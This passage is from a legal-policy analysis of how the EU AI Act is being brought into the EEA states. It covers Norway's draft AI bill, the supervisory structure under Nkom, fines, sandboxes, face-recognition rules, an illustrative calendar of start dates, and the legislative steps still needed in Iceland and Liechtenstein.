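These laws mainly bind the employer, while the AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider before the tool reaches any customer. The firm can therefore sell the tool in Oslo without the technical file or conformity assessment that the AI Act will require in Stockholm, although careful customers may ask for similar documents to meet their own obligations. Maintaining two versions is expensive, so a firm that plans to sell in both cities has good reason to build to the EU standard from the start.

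### An illustrative calendar

The Joint Committee held its 2026 summer meeting on 5 June (Stortinget, 2026), so this example uses 4 June 2027 as the date on which it incorporates the Act and the omnibus together. In the example, Norway makes its planned Article 103 reservation, the Storting consents in the autumn, and Norway is the last of the three states to finish, notifying the others on 20 October. The decision then enters into force on 1 December 2027, one day before the EU's rules for high-risk uses begin. If the national laws are ready on the same day, the rules start as follows.

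| Rule | Start in the EU | Start in the three states | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | 1 December 2027 | About 34 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 1 December 2027 | About 28 months |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | 1 December 2027 | About 16 months |
| Prohibitions added by the omnibus | 2 December 2026 | 1 December 2027 | About 12 months |
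| High-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | None |
| High-risk products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | None |

The first four rules will start later in Norway than in the EU whatever happens next. The high-risk rules can still start at the same time in both, but there is little time to spare. With a reservation in place, the last notification must arrive by 31 October 2027 for high-risk uses and by 30 June 2028 for high-risk products. If Norway notified in November 2027, the decision would enter into force on 1 January 2028, too late for the rules on high-risk uses to start at the same time as in the EU.

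Provisional application could begin on 4 December 2027, but this would not shorten the delay for companies in Norway and Iceland, which would still have no duties until the national laws were in place.

A later decision is at least as likely. The committee could adopt the Act in December 2027, which would roughly match the pace of the Data Governance Act and the carbon border levy. If the last notification then came in June 2028, the Act would take effect on 1 August 2028. The rules for high-risk uses would start eight months late, but the Act would be in effect one day before the rules for high-risk products are due to start.

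The Storting could save time by consenting before the committee decides. It has done so for a December 2022 EU regulation on public datasets, according to a July 2026 Norwegian government list of acts for incorporation (Regjeringen, 2026). If it did the same for the AI Act, and Iceland and Liechtenstein had no outstanding requirements, the decision could take effect within days of its adoption.

Under Protocol 1 to the EEA Agreement, an EU act's own provisions on entry into force do not apply to the three states, even for dates that have already passed. The agreement determines their dates instead. The GDPR started to apply in the EU on 25 May 2018 but in the EEA EFTA states on 20 July 2018, when the Joint Committee's decision entered into force. The EU's disclosure rules for sustainable finance applied from March 2021, while Norway's law implementing them took effect in January 2023. Companies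 did not become liable for the months in between in either case. Section 97 of Norway's Constitution also prohibits retroactive laws, so an authority could not fine the Oslo firm for something it did before the AI Act became Norwegian law.

The Act gives models that were on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. In the calendar above, that date passes four months before the Act takes effect in Norway, so a provider that had sold its model only in Norway would get no grace period unless the adaptation text set a new date. Joint Committee decisions on financial services have sometimes done this, replacing an EU date with one counted from the decision's own entry into force.

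It is also unclear whether the recruitment tool's earlier sales in Oslo would qualify it for the grace period for existing high-risk systems, because they took place before Norway was part of the Act's market. If they do not, the firm would have to bring even an unchanged tool up to the new standard before selling it to another customer in Oslo.

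## The national laws in preparation in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

The Oslo firm's duties in Norway depend on Norwegian legislation as well as on the Joint Committee. On 30 June 2025 the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance sent the draft Norwegian AI bill (*KI-loven*) out for consultation until 30 September, and it received nearly 150 responses. Norwegian ministries normally answer such responses in the bill they send to the Storting. The ministry has not yet sent this one, so most of the criticism still has no official answer.

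### What the Norwegian AI bill would do

The central provision of Norway's bill would give the AI Act the force of Norwegian law. The consultation paper follows the Act's structure, according to *Høring* (2025), a letter from Norway's medical association (Legeforeningen) to its branches. The rest of the bill covers matters the Act leaves to each country, such as which authorities supervise companies and whether they can fine public bodies.

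The bill would also let the government add detail later through regulations. Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, supports this in its response, *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), because the authorities can make the rules more specific as they gain experience with the Act. The drawback is that the Storting would settle fewer questions itself, and companies might learn some details late.

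The EEA Agreement does not cover Svalbard, the Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, so one of the bill's powers would let the government extend the AI Act there and to the continental shelf, where Norway's oil platforms stand.

### How much Norway can decide for itself

The ministry wrote that the Act leaves limited room for national adjustments. In Universitetet i Oslo's *Høringssvar* (2025), six legal scholars accept that the Act aims at full harmonisation, so countries cannot set their own requirements on matters it regulates. But they argue that Norway may still restrict the use of AI in particular sectors and give more rights to the people affected, and they ask the ministry to explain how far Norway can go. They mention Italy as a country that has used this freedom. For example, Italy's AI law of September 2025 requires lawyers and other professionals to tell clients which AI systems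 they use.

Norway probably could not require the Oslo firm to produce a second technical file for the recruitment tool, because that would add a national condition for selling a product the Act already regulates. It has more freedom to regulate how employers use the tool. Article 2(11) of the Act expressly allows countries to give workers stronger protection when employers use AI, so Norway could, for instance, require an employer to consult employee representatives before using the rankings.

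Business groups want Norway to use this freedom sparingly. TEK Norge, a trade association for technology companies, asks in its *Høringssvar* (2025) for rules as close as possible to the EU's, the same starting dates, and official guidance that adds no requirements. The guidance matters almost as much as the law to a firm that sells in both Norway and Sweden, because if Norwegian guidance required a test that Swedish guidance did not, the firm would have to run it for its Norwegian customers.

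So far, the government's position has sounded closer to TEK Norge's. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance announced the government's plans in March 2025 in *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025). In it, the trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, argued that following the same rules as the rest of Europe would make it easier for Norwegian companies to compete. Her argument leaves largely open whether Norway will set its own rules for the use of AI in workplaces, schools or hospitals, where the scholars see the most room for them.

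### Who would supervise AI in Norway

The government chose the main authorities before it published the draft. It had asked DFØ, the Norwegian agency for public administration and financial management, to study the options. DFØ's *Forvaltningsstruktur for KI-forordningen* (2024) compares how other European countries organise the work, identifies the need for different kinds of AI expertise as a challenge and sets out possible tasks for an authority that would coordinate supervision and act as the national contact point. In March 2025 the government gave this role to Nkom, the Norwegian Communications Authority, which regulates telecoms and postal services.

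| Task | Body |
|---|---|
| Coordination, contact with the EU, and supervision of high-risk uses such as recruitment unless the government decides otherwise | Nkom |
| Supervision in their own fields | Sector authorities |
| Accreditation of the bodies that test and certify AI systems | Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body |
| Advice and the regulatory sandbox | AI Norway, a unit of the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) |

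Article 74 of the AI Act determines part of this division. The authorities that already supervise a regulated product, such as a medical device, normally supervise the AI in it too, and financial supervisors cover banks' use of high-risk AI. Nkom gets much of the rest. *Norges KI-tilsyn*, a presentation by Eckhoff, a senior adviser at Nkom, lists market surveillance, guidance, coordination with sector authorities and contact with the AI Office and the AI Board among Nkom's main tasks.

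Suppose the Oslo firm's recruitment tool systematically ranks women too low. Nkom would investigate whether the firm had broken the AI Act and would have to notify other bodies whose field the breach affected, such as the Anti-Discrimination Tribunal or the Labour Inspection Authority. The scholars at Universitetet i Oslo see no obvious problem with this arrangement, but suggest that these specialist bodies could play a larger role in cases about recruitment and education. They also want Nkom and the sector authorities to agree on how to share information about planned inspections, so that they do not inspect the same system separately.

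Nkom's independence is more controversial. Article 70 of the Act requires national authorities to work independently and without bias. The ministry considered the bill's safeguards sufficient but asked for views on them, as Nkom notes in its response. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2025), Norway's equality ombud, wants stronger protection for Nkom's independence. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Consumer Council, asks for an independent supervisor and an independent appeals body. *Juss og rettssikkerhet. Fra regulering til etterlevelse*, the response from Juristforbundet, an association of more than 24,000 lawyers and law students, opposes appeals to a ministry.

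Their concern has a practical basis. Under Norway's general administrative law, appeals against an agency's decision go to the ministry above it, unless a statute names another body. Nkom answers to the digitalisation ministry, and so does Digdir, whose job includes getting more of the public sector to use AI. If Nkom fined a state agency over an AI system, an appeal to the ministry would leave the final administrative decision to a government that wants agencies to adopt such systems.

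Norway already has an alternative model in its data protection law. The government cannot instruct the Data Protection Authority in individual cases, and an independent board hears appeals against the authority's decisions. Luxembourg has gone further and made its data protection authority responsible for the AI Act. Denmark chose a digitalisation agency and Finland a transport and communications agency, as the Oslo scholars point out. Norway's choice of Nkom is therefore not unusual, and an independent appeals body would address much of the criticism without replacing Nkom.

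The equality ombud also fears that the Act relies too much on companies assessing themselves. That is a fair description of how it treats the recruitment tool, which nobody outside the firm has to approve before it reaches employers. Applicants would therefore depend on Nkom having the staff and expertise to find faults afterwards. The scholars at Universitetet i Oslo add that courts may need many years to clarify the rules, and that much of what companies and certifiers learn during conformity assessment will stay confidential. They want the ministry to consider other ways of resolving unclear points.

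### Fines and the sandbox

The Act caps fines for companies at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and at €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of most other duties. The cap is whichever amount is higher for large companies, and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. If the Oslo firm had an annual turnover of €10 million and broke the rules on high-risk systems, its maximum fine would be €300,000.

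Article 99(8) lets each country decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The Norwegian ministry proposed allowing such fines and leaving out criminal penalties, according to *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the response from Norway's national human rights institution (NIM). Juristforbundet supports fines on public bodies.

Many high-risk uses of AI are in the public sector, including decisions on welfare benefits and school admission. One objection to fining state agencies is that it only moves money from one public account to another, but Norway already fines public bodies for data protection breaches. In 2022, after a ransomware attack, the Data Protection Authority fined the municipality of Østre Toten 4 million kroner for poor security. If public bodies were exempt from fines under the AI Act, a private employer could be fined for misusing a recruitment tool while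 a municipality could misuse the same tool without a fine.

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which companies develop and test a product under the authorities' guidance before selling it. The AI Act requires every country to have access to at least one. According to the ministry's note on Europalov, participants remain liable for harm to others, but they avoid fines if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authorities' guidance in good faith. In a sandbox, the Oslo firm could test the tool on old job applications and correct biased rankings before an employer relied on them.

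The Norwegian sandbox belongs to AI Norway, which the government has already launched. The Act ties protection from fines to guidance from the competent authorities, and Digdir is not a supervisor, so Nkom or another supervisor in the relevant field will have to take part. The government has announced that Digdir, Nkom and the Data Protection Authority will work together, but companies cannot get the Act's protection from fines in Norway until the Act applies there.

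### Police use and face recognition

One of the main disagreements was over the rules on police use of AI, which largely fall outside the EEA Agreement. In 2024 the ministry had singled out only Article 74(8). The consultation paper went further and listed the bans in Article 5(1)(d), (g) and (h), the accompanying rules in Article 5(2) to (6), and Article 26(10), where they concern law enforcement. Recitals 40 and 41 of the Act list the same provisions for Ireland and Denmark, so the ministry has in effect adopted that solution.

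The ministry then asked whether Norway should introduce similar rules voluntarily, and concluded that it did not need to legislate on the bans. Section 113 of Norway's Constitution and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights require a clear legal basis for intrusive surveillance. No Norwegian statute gives the police such a basis for live face recognition in public places or for predicting from a profile whether someone will commit a crime, so the ministry reasoned that both are already illegal. It did propose extra safeguards for searches of recorded footage, in line with Article 26(10) of the AI Act.

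Norway's Data Protection Authority wants the country to adopt the parts of the AI Act that fall outside the EEA Agreement as well. The scholars at the University of Oslo largely agree with the ministry's reading of current law but would still write the bans into the Norwegian AI bill or the Police Act, to make them clearer and more predictable. They also object that "law enforcement" has no precise limits, since some administrative agencies may think they enforce the law too. If the adaptation text does not define the term, an inspectorate that uses AI to choose which companies to visit may not know whether the AI Act's rules apply to it.

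An explicit ban would offer limited protection, because the Storting could repeal it by an ordinary majority, just as it could pass a law allowing live face recognition today. But a government that wanted to permit the technology would have to ask the Storting to lift the ban, which would make the change easier to notice. NIM also stresses that human rights law limits police use of AI regardless of what the EEA Agreement covers.

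Norway's Data Protection Authority and Consumer Council want a national ban on remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, usually by their faces. The Consumer Council is particularly concerned about commercial use, which the Act's ban on live identification does not cover. In Denmark, for instance, the football club Brøndby began scanning spectators' faces at its stadium in 2019 to keep out banned supporters, with permission from the Danish data protection authority.

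The Consumer Council relies on Article 5(5) of the Act, which allows countries to pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification. Norway would hardly need this permission to restrict police use, since it is free to legislate on that outside the EEA Agreement. The permission matters more for shops and stadiums, where the Act will bind Norway. The main uncertainty is whether it covers commercial use. A company could argue that it does not, because the rest of Article 5(5) deals with law enforcement. Norway could also rely on Article 9(4) of the GDPR, which allows countries to set further conditions for processing biometric data.

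The Ministry of Justice and Public Security held a separate consultation from 21 November 2025 to 26 January 2026. Europalov lists the consultation among the steps on the AI Act but gives only the dates. The ministry is responsible for police legislation, so it would normally propose any changes to the Police Act, even if the digitalisation ministry remains in charge of the Norwegian AI bill.

### The rights of people affected by AI

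The consultation also covered the framework convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation to which all three states belong. Norway signed the convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it. The ministry believed that the Norwegian AI bill, together with existing law, would meet the convention's requirements.

The Oslo scholars disagree, citing the example of a hospital patient. Under Article 86 of the Act, a person can demand an explanation when a decision with significant effects on them relies on certain high-risk systems, such as a recruitment tool. The article does not cover systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A patient whose diagnosis depends on such a device would have no right under the Act to an explanation, or even to know that the hospital had used AI. Article 14 of the convention is broader,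 requiring states to make relevant information available about AI systems that may significantly affect human rights.

The ministry answers that Norwegian administrative law already requires agencies to explain their decisions and allow appeals, whatever technology they use. This is a reasonable defence for decisions on welfare benefits. The scholars reply that rights people must infer from general rules are unclear and unpredictable. They want the ministry to review each sector's legislation and add specific rights where they are missing. They appear to have the stronger case on medical devices, where the gap follows directly from the wording of the Act.

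### A timetable that has slipped

In March 2025 the government planned for the Norwegian law to take effect from late summer 2026. The minister, Karianne Tung, said Norway would be on the same starting line as the rest of the EU. By 2 August 2026, according to Digi.no, the government instead planned to hold a consultation in the autumn on the EU's changes to the Act and hoped to send a bill to the Storting in spring 2027. Tung warned that progress depended partly on the talks with the EU about adaptations and incorporation.

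Torgeir Micaelsen had succeeded Tung by mid-September. *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi* (Haraldsen, 2026), a commentary in the trade magazine Computerworld, advised the new minister to begin with an entirely new national AI strategy. Micaelsen kept to Tung's plan for the consultation, which opened on 30 October and covers the Digital Omnibus on AI. He expects the changes to give businesses simpler requirements and more opportunities to test new products, according to Teige.

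Norwegian consultations normally last three months, with a minimum of six weeks. If this one lasts three months, it will end on 30 January 2027, leaving the ministry only a few months to assess the responses and finish a bill by spring. That is feasible because the ministry has had the responses to the main draft for more than a year. But spring 2027 is only an ambition, since the ministry's November note on Europalov still gave no date.

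The Storting can pass an implementing law before the Joint Committee makes its decision. In 2018 it passed the law implementing the GDPR before the committee had incorporated that regulation, and the law took effect on the same day as the committee's decision. This is harder with the AI Act while the adaptation text is unknown. Without that text, the Storting could approve Nkom's role and the rules on fines for public bodies, but it could not yet write the provisions on who may inspect or fine a provider of general-purpose AI models in Norway.

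### Iceland

Iceland's parliament, the Althingi, will have to give the Act legal force and decide who supervises companies, who hears appeals and whether authorities can fine public bodies. It is unclear which authority will have the main role and when a law will be ready.

Iceland can act quickly once the terms are known, as it did with the GDPR. Its data protection law took effect on 15 July 2018, five days before the regulation became binding under the EEA Agreement. But Iceland already had a data protection authority to build on. For the AI Act, the country of about 400,000 people has to find specialists in machine learning, product safety and fundamental rights. It needs many of the same skills as Norway for a much smaller market.

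### Liechtenstein

Liechtenstein needs no law to adopt the AI Act, but it does need legislation to name its authorities and give them powers to investigate and fine. The equivalent legislation for the GDPR took effect on 1 January 2019, more than five months after the regulation itself. A similar delay with the AI Act could leave companies with duties that no authority can fully enforce. As in Iceland, it is unclear which body will supervise compliance.

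The Act allows countries to set up a regulatory sandbox jointly, which can reduce the work for a small administration. Once the Act is part of the EEA Agreement, Liechtenstein could share one with a larger neighbour such as Austria.

A state can also legislate before the Joint Committee acts, as Liechtenstein did with the EU's crypto-asset rules. Its law took effect in February 2025, while the EEA parties were still working on incorporation. Any of the three states could in principle copy parts of the AI Act into national law in the same way. Companies in that state would then take on the duties early, without gaining easier access to the EU market.
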